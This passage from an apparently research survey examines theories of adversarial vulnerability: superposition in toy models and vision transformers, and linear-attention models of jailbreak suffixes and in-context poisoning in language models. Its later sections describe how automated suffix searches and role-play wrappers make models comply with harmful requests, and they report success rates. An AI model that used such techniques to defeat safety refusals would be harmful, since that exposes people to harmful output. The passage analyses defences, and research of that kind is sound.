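| Two hidden dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five hidden dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. The number of classes cannot explain this difference. Having more classes could make a network easier to fool even without superposition, because each input then has more boundaries nearby, but that would make the ten-class network the less robust one.

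With as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. The network was robust because the correct label depends only on sums of the inputs, and a linear network with enough dimensions can compute those sums exactly, so any perturbation that changes its answer must also change the correct answer. The robust accuracies for one class per dimension are still below 100%, perhaps because they also count ordinary mistakes and perturbations that change the correct answer.

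This shows that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. But the task has an exact rule that people can write down, unlike recognising a cat. A network with enough dimensions for every feature could still learn a fragile rule for photographs, for instance by relying on patterns that people cannot see.

### Why attacks transfer

The same model could explain why attacks transfer between networks. The best attack depends only on the inner products between feature directions, so rotating all the directions together leaves it unchanged. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation are therefore vulnerable to the same attacks.

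Stevinson and colleagues controlled how the networks arranged features by changing which features tended to be active together. When the features were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. In a third dataset, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. This made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

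The result makes shared geometry a plausible reason that attacks transfer between networks, but other proxy models explain transfer without superposition. Vardi and colleagues' two-layer networks, for example, share a weakness because they share their training data.

### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, deep networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final class scores. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car should then also change the scores of unrelated classes such as horse and ship, depending on how their directions overlap with the difference between the car and truck directions.

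For each successful attack, they used the final layer's weights to predict the effect on every class. They compared this prediction with how strongly the pixel perturbation pushed towards each class, leaving out the original and new classes because those would agree automatically. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
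|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 is high partly because there are only two dimensions. To favour the new class over the old one, an attack must move the activations in a direction within 90° of the predicted one. If the direction were random within that range, and the classes were spread evenly around a circle, the correlation would average about 0.64. The measured value should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero. It is still higher, so the theory does have some predictive power.

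In ResNet-50 networks, which were at least 94% accurate at every width, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the bottleneck widened. The low accuracy of the narrowest transformer therefore does not explain the pattern.

The theory predicts this fall, because wider bottlenecks leave less overlap between the classes. If that overlap were the main reason for the vulnerability, the wider networks should also have been harder to attack. But the attacks defeated about 80% of the images that the narrowest transformer had classified correctly, and about 85% of those that the widest one had. In the toy task, by contrast, removing the compression stopped every attack.

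Stevinson and colleagues use the accuracy figures to argue against the alternative explanation that narrow networks are fragile simply because they have less capacity. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. The argument is reasonable, but the same figures are also evidence against overlapping classes being the main cause of the fragility.

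Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are about as wide as the widest case, or wider. The transformer's layers have 384 dimensions, far more than ten classes need, so overlap between class directions explains little about attacks on these networks. Other networks compress much more in their final layer. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096.

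Superposition in earlier layers could also cause the remaining vulnerability. Those layers may represent thousands of features, such as textures and shapes, and the ten class directions contain no information about how those features overlap. Testing this first requires a reliable way to find the features.

### Weight decay and pretrained networks

A network can compress its representation even without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay and counted how many dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the final representation. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

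They suggest that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. The experiment shows that weight decay changed the pattern of the attacks, but not that it made them more successful. In the bottleneck experiment, the pattern changed greatly while accuracy under attack stayed almost the same. The strong pattern also required much more weight decay than the 0.1 used in the main experiments. Boundary tilting implies that regularisation should instead improve robustness, and Tanay and Griffin found that stronger weight decay made a small convolutional network more robust. Measuring the transformers' accuracy under attack as weight decay rises would show which effect is larger.

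Stevinson and colleagues found an exception when they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the ten classes were then about equally spaced in the bottleneck, in an order that varied with the random seed. If shared geometry makes attacks transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks. Testing this would be useful because many practical systems start from pretrained networks.

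### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on networks of several sizes, from a single hidden layer to ResNet-18. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activations into features and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is

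F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F is 4 when four features have equal shares of the activation, but about 1.2 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

Adversarial training increased the number of features by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in later layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, and those without it by dropping them.

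This contradicts the simple prediction but may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results. Their ResNet-18 had to separate 1,000 classes instead of ten, so it probably had less spare capacity. A count of features also doesn't measure how they overlap, and a robust network might store more features in a less harmful arrangement.

Both results depend on sparse autoencoders, which are not fully reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such methods can find interpretable features even in networks without superposition. Bereska and colleagues warn that changing an autoencoder's settings can change the count, and they recommend using the count only to compare networks measured in the same way.

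*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units to test which features adversarial training removes. The data contained 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

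Elimadi identifies the weak features with the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images. On this view, adversarial training discards features that an attacker can easily change, and superposition falls because fewer features remain. But the experiment made this outcome very likely. The attacker's budget, a tenth of the average input length, was several times the largest value a weak feature could have, so the attacker could overwrite any weak feature and the network had little reason to keep it. The result also suggests that less superposition may be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

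### Primary cause or one cause among several

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary explanation of adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient to produce them. The narrower claim has much better support, because the toy task proves it for one kind of network and the experiments with different amounts of compression show that the effect can be large.

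Superposition is not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. A logistic regression model has no hidden layer in which to store extra features, yet FGSM fools it easily. Superposition could still be the main cause in deep networks. To show that it is, researchers would have to remove it from a network's inner layers without changing much else, and then find that most of the vulnerability disappeared. The closest experiment so far widened the bottleneck in vision transformers, which left the vulnerability intact. In their survey, Shi and colleagues accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but say it is unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

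### The four tests

The toy models pass the existence test and, unlike most proxies, also yield a clear prediction about when attacks should disappear. That prediction fails for the class directions of vision transformers, and nobody has tested it for the features in earlier layers.

In the toy task, the predicted direction is nearly exact, but linear algebra guarantees most of that agreement. In image classifiers, the overlaps predict which other classes an attack will affect when the bottleneck is narrow, but they do not predict which pixels will change, because the earlier layers determine that. The kernel of a very wide network gives a more detailed prediction, since it specifies a change to every pixel.

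Superposition has so far explained little about the size of attacks. If the 1,000 ImageNet classes were spread evenly over ResNet-18's last 512 dimensions, the overlaps would increase an attacker's effect on a class score by a factor of √(1000/512), or about 1.4. This increase is far too small to explain why changes of about one brightness step per pixel can fool an ImageNet classifier. Superposition in many layers could have a larger combined effect, but nobody has calculated it for a real network.

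In toy models, giving a network more dimensions or fewer features to store made it less vulnerable to attack. In vision transformers, however, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Adversarial training makes deep networks more robust, but in Bereska and colleagues' experiments the number of features often grew as robustness improved.

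## Linear regression inside a transformer as a model of language-model attacks

The deep networks in the earlier sections mostly classify images. Language models can fail in a different way, called a *jailbreak*, in which a user rewords a harmful request or adds text to it and the model complies instead of refusing as it normally would. Language models are transformers, networks built from *attention* layers, in which each position in a text draws information from other positions. The proxy for a language model in this section is a single attention layer, simplified until it performs one step of linear regression.

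### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can often solve a new case from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. To study it, researchers use prompts made of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), where each label is yᵢ = w·xᵢ and the hidden vector w differs from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a query x_q, and the model has to predict w·x_q.

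An ordinary attention layer uses a softmax function to decide how much weight each position gets. *Linear self-attention* omits the softmax, and after training its prediction is

ŷ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · W x_q)

where W is a matrix learned in training. If W is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is what one step of gradient descent would give: start with all regression weights at zero, take one step to reduce the squared error on the N examples, and apply the new weights to x_q. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports an almost perfect match between a trained layer of this kind and one gradient step.

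The trained solution has a formula because the average squared error is a quadratic function of W. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training with infinitely small steps reaches the global minimum from a suitable starting point. If the inputs have d independent features with variance 1, the trained W simply multiplies by

N / (N + d + 1)

With 40 examples and 20 features, the multiplier is 0.66. Even then, the layer's squared error is on average 34% of the squared error from always predicting zero. Least squares, which finds the weights that best fit the examples, would recover w exactly.

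### One altered example is enough

An attacker who alters some of the examples is attacking the transformer at test time, because its weights are fixed. But the examples are also the training data for the regression inside the transformer, so the attack resembles poisoning too.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can make a linear attention layer output any number by replacing a single example. Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the examples are at x = 1, −1, 1 and −1, the query is at 1, and W = 1. Each example contributes 0.5, so the prediction is 2. To change the prediction to 10, the attacker needs one example to contribute 8.5, so the product of its x and y must be 34. The attacker can keep x = 1 and change the label from 2 to 34, or keep the label and change x to 17.

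The theorem does not limit the size of the change, which has to grow with the number of examples. With 400 examples, the altered label would have to be 3,202. Least squares has a similar weakness, because its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels.

Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, which has softmax attention and several layers, on the same task with 20 features and 40 examples. On an eight-layer model, a gradient-based search could usually force a chosen output by altering one example's input, but it generally had to alter several labels to do the same. With linear attention, one label is enough. The search may have been too weak to find one-label attacks on the transformer, because it also had difficulty attacking least squares through one label, which is almost always possible in principle.

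Adversarial training on attacks that altered three examples also made the transformers much more robust to attacks that altered seven. Adding layers did not consistently improve robustness. (*Bigger Is Safer*, by Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), derives a bound in which larger models tolerate larger shifts, but it assumes that one linear layer can perform ridge regression, which requires a matrix inverse that such a layer cannot compute.) Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion. The formula for linear attention predicts the same pattern, because it gives each example a weight of 1/N.

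### Attacks that miss their target

If a GPT-2-style transformer solved the task with one gradient step, an attack computed from the linear formula should make it output the attacker's chosen number. Anwar and colleagues found that these attacks produced the chosen number on trained linear attention layers, but not on GPT-2-style transformers of any depth they tested. The attacks still caused large errors in the transformers, which is unsurprising because the altered example can lie far outside the training data.

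Other researchers had proposed that these transformers perform least squares. Attacks computed on least squares had a similar effect on some of the transformers, but not all. Attacks computed on the transformers transferred less well to least squares. The two methods' predictions differed much more under these attacks, so the transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

Attacks also transferred well between small transformers that differed only in their random seed, but poorly between larger ones. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers with the same architecture and training may learn different algorithms. They acknowledge that transfer experiments cannot identify those algorithms.

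### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

Many jailbreaks follow a harmful request with a *suffix*, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen by an automated search. Longer suffixes tend to work better, but finding them during adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use linear attention to estimate how long the training suffixes need to be.

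In their model, the attacker adds M examples to the N clean ones and can move each added input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, without changing its label. Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, because the exact value is too hard to work with. For independent features with variance 1, the trained layer's multiplier is

1 / (1 + (d + 1)/(N + M) + ε²d · M²/(N + M)²)

This explains the paper's main result, a square-root rule. Suppose N is fixed and much larger than M, and the last term dominates:

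1. An attack with M_test altered examples can shift the prediction by an amount proportional to M_test times the multiplier.
2. Training on attacks with M_train altered examples shrinks the multiplier in proportion to 1/M_train².
3. The damage is therefore proportional to M_test/M_train², and it stays constant if M_train grows as the square root of M_test.

Training on 20 altered examples should thus protect as well against 400 as training on 10 protects against 100.

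The layer becomes robust by responding less to every example, including clean ones. The table applies the theorem to an attack that alters 100 examples, when N = 100, d = 20 and each perturbation can be about as long as the input. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer.

| Altered examples in training | Multiplier | Upper bound on average error under attack |
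|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 2,802 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 240 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 40.4 |

A layer that ignored its input and always predicted zero would have an average error of 10, whatever the attacker did. The theorem's bound is at least 40 here, so it does not prove that the trained layer does better. The bound is loose, but the actual error after training on ten altered examples would still be above 30.

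### The square-root rule in language models

Fu and colleagues tested the rule on Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in versions with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained the models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120. When training and testing used the same search method, attack success correlated with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes.

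They also trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which the attack produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

| Tokens in the attack | 5 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Trained on 5-token suffixes | 11% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| Trained on 20-token suffixes | 12% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

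Short training suffixes can clearly protect against much longer attacks. It is less clear that the square root is the right rule. Many quantities that rise with attack length and fall with training length would also correlate with attack success, and Fu and colleagues did not compare it with any alternatives.

If only the ratio of attack length to training length mattered, an 80-token attack on the model trained with 20 tokens should succeed as often as a 20-token attack on the one trained with 5. The rates in the table are 6% and 30%. Under the square-root rule, the 80-token attack should instead match a 5-token attack on the second model, which succeeded 11% of the time. The square-root rule is closer in this rough comparison, but longer attacks on the model trained with 20 tokens were no more successful than short ones, which neither rule predicts.

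The training also helped against a jailbreak that the theory does not cover, which wraps the request in a role-play story and adds no suffix. Training on 20-token suffixes cut this jailbreak's success rate from 76% to zero on the smaller Vicuna and from 89% to zero on Qwen. The models seem to have learned to refuse harmful requests more generally, whereas the linear layer only learns to respond less to its examples.

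### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *Continuous adversarial training* uses PGD to perturb these numbers, which is much faster than searching for adversarial text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), this training took about 15 minutes for models with seven or eight billion parameters. A perturbed embedding may not correspond to any real token, so it is not obvious why this training protects against attacks made of text.

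To explain it, Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix to the linear attention layer. Training perturbs each embedded example by up to ε, while the attacker later changes M of the original inputs by up to ρ each. Apart from constants, they bound the error under attack by

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σs are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. (M should probably be M², because the attacker can make all the altered examples push the prediction the same way.) The bound falls as ε grows, again because training makes the layer respond less to its examples.

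The bound is also lower when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore propose adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to β times the sum of squared differences between the singular values and their mean. They tested this on six language models. The table reports attack success for the same search method as before, now averaged over five attempts per request. Usefulness is how often a judge model rated the answers better than an older model's, adjusted for length. Each cell gives the results for the original model, continuous adversarial training, and the version with the penalty.

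| Model | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85% / 13% / 16% | 77% / 37% / 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% / 7% / 8% | 91% / 16% / 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% / 24% / 16% | 87% / 68% / 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% / 3% / 2% | 86% / 46% / 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% / 21% / 17% | 91% / 77% / 74% |
| Gemma-2B | 42% / 18% / 16% | 64% / 42% / 40% |

Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better balance of robustness and usefulness. Vicuna is their best example, since it kept far more of its usefulness and lost little robustness. Llama 3.1, however, became much less useful with almost no gain in robustness.

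The penalty may not be responsible for the improvements. The version with the penalty also gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could by itself make a model more useful. A run with the lower safety weight and no penalty would separate the two changes. Raising β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen, which Fu and Wang attribute to the way the optimiser rescales gradients. They also used the same ε for every model, so the comparison does not test the theorem's main prediction, that a larger ε gives more robustness.

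### From number pairs to text

Fu and colleagues defend the analogy with language models by representing each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that swapping one token for another is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √2. But a real attacker can only choose from a fixed vocabulary, while the attacker in the theory can move an input to any point within a set distance. Each token in a text is also both an input and the correct prediction for the position before it, so changing a token changes both, whereas the attack in the theory leaves the labels unchanged. Linear attention also ignores the order of the examples, so nothing in the theory is specific to suffixes.

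The attackers' goals also differ, since any large error counts as a success in the regression task, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer. A layer that always predicts zero is most like a language model that refuses every request, which is safe but useless. The loss of usefulness in the table is consistent with this analogy, but many other accounts of adversarial training also predict some loss.

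So far, experiments on language models support the direction of the theory's predictions more than its mechanism. A lower attack success rate could mean that the model responds less to the suffix or that it has a stronger habit of refusing. If the mechanism is right, attention's response to the suffix should fall roughly as 1/M_train² as training suffixes get longer. Fu and colleagues trained only the query and key matrices, which play the role of W, so researchers could measure the suffix's influence in these models directly.

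Theory has made more progress on the number of layers. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies multi-layer linear transformers that classify points from two Gaussian classes. The attacker perturbs the query but not the in-context examples. With enough layers, training tasks and examples, adversarial training brings the error under attack close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve, even on tasks the transformer has never seen. Ordinary training generally cannot do this, even with unlimited data.

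Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax attention on pairs of image classes that were absent from training. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet and from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256, while clean accuracy fell by 10.4 and 3.4 points, respectively. Adversarial training therefore also helps deeper transformers with softmax attention, but the experiment does not test the theory of suffixes because it used images and the attacks changed the query.

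### The four tests

Linear attention predicts that an attacker can control a transformer's regression output by altering very few examples. GPT-2-style transformers did have this weakness, although least squares would have predicted it too.

The formula also gives the direction of the attack. If the features are independent, the most efficient way to alter an input is to move it along the line of the query. Attacks built from this formula caused errors on GPT-2-style transformers, but not the errors the attacks were meant to cause. The proxy does not predict which tokens an attacker should choose for language models.

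The proxy correctly predicts that the proportion of altered examples matters more than their number, at least in transformers trained on regression. In language models, the square-root rule fits the limited evidence better than a plain ratio of lengths. The rule describes how the necessary training length should grow but does not predict how many tokens a successful jailbreak needs.

Adversarial training worked on GPT-2-style transformers and on language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but almost any theory would predict that training against an attack makes it less successful. Experiments give good support to the more distinctive prediction that training on short attacks can protect against much longer ones. The evidence that evening out the singular values of the embedding matrix helps is much weaker, because no experiment has isolated its effect.
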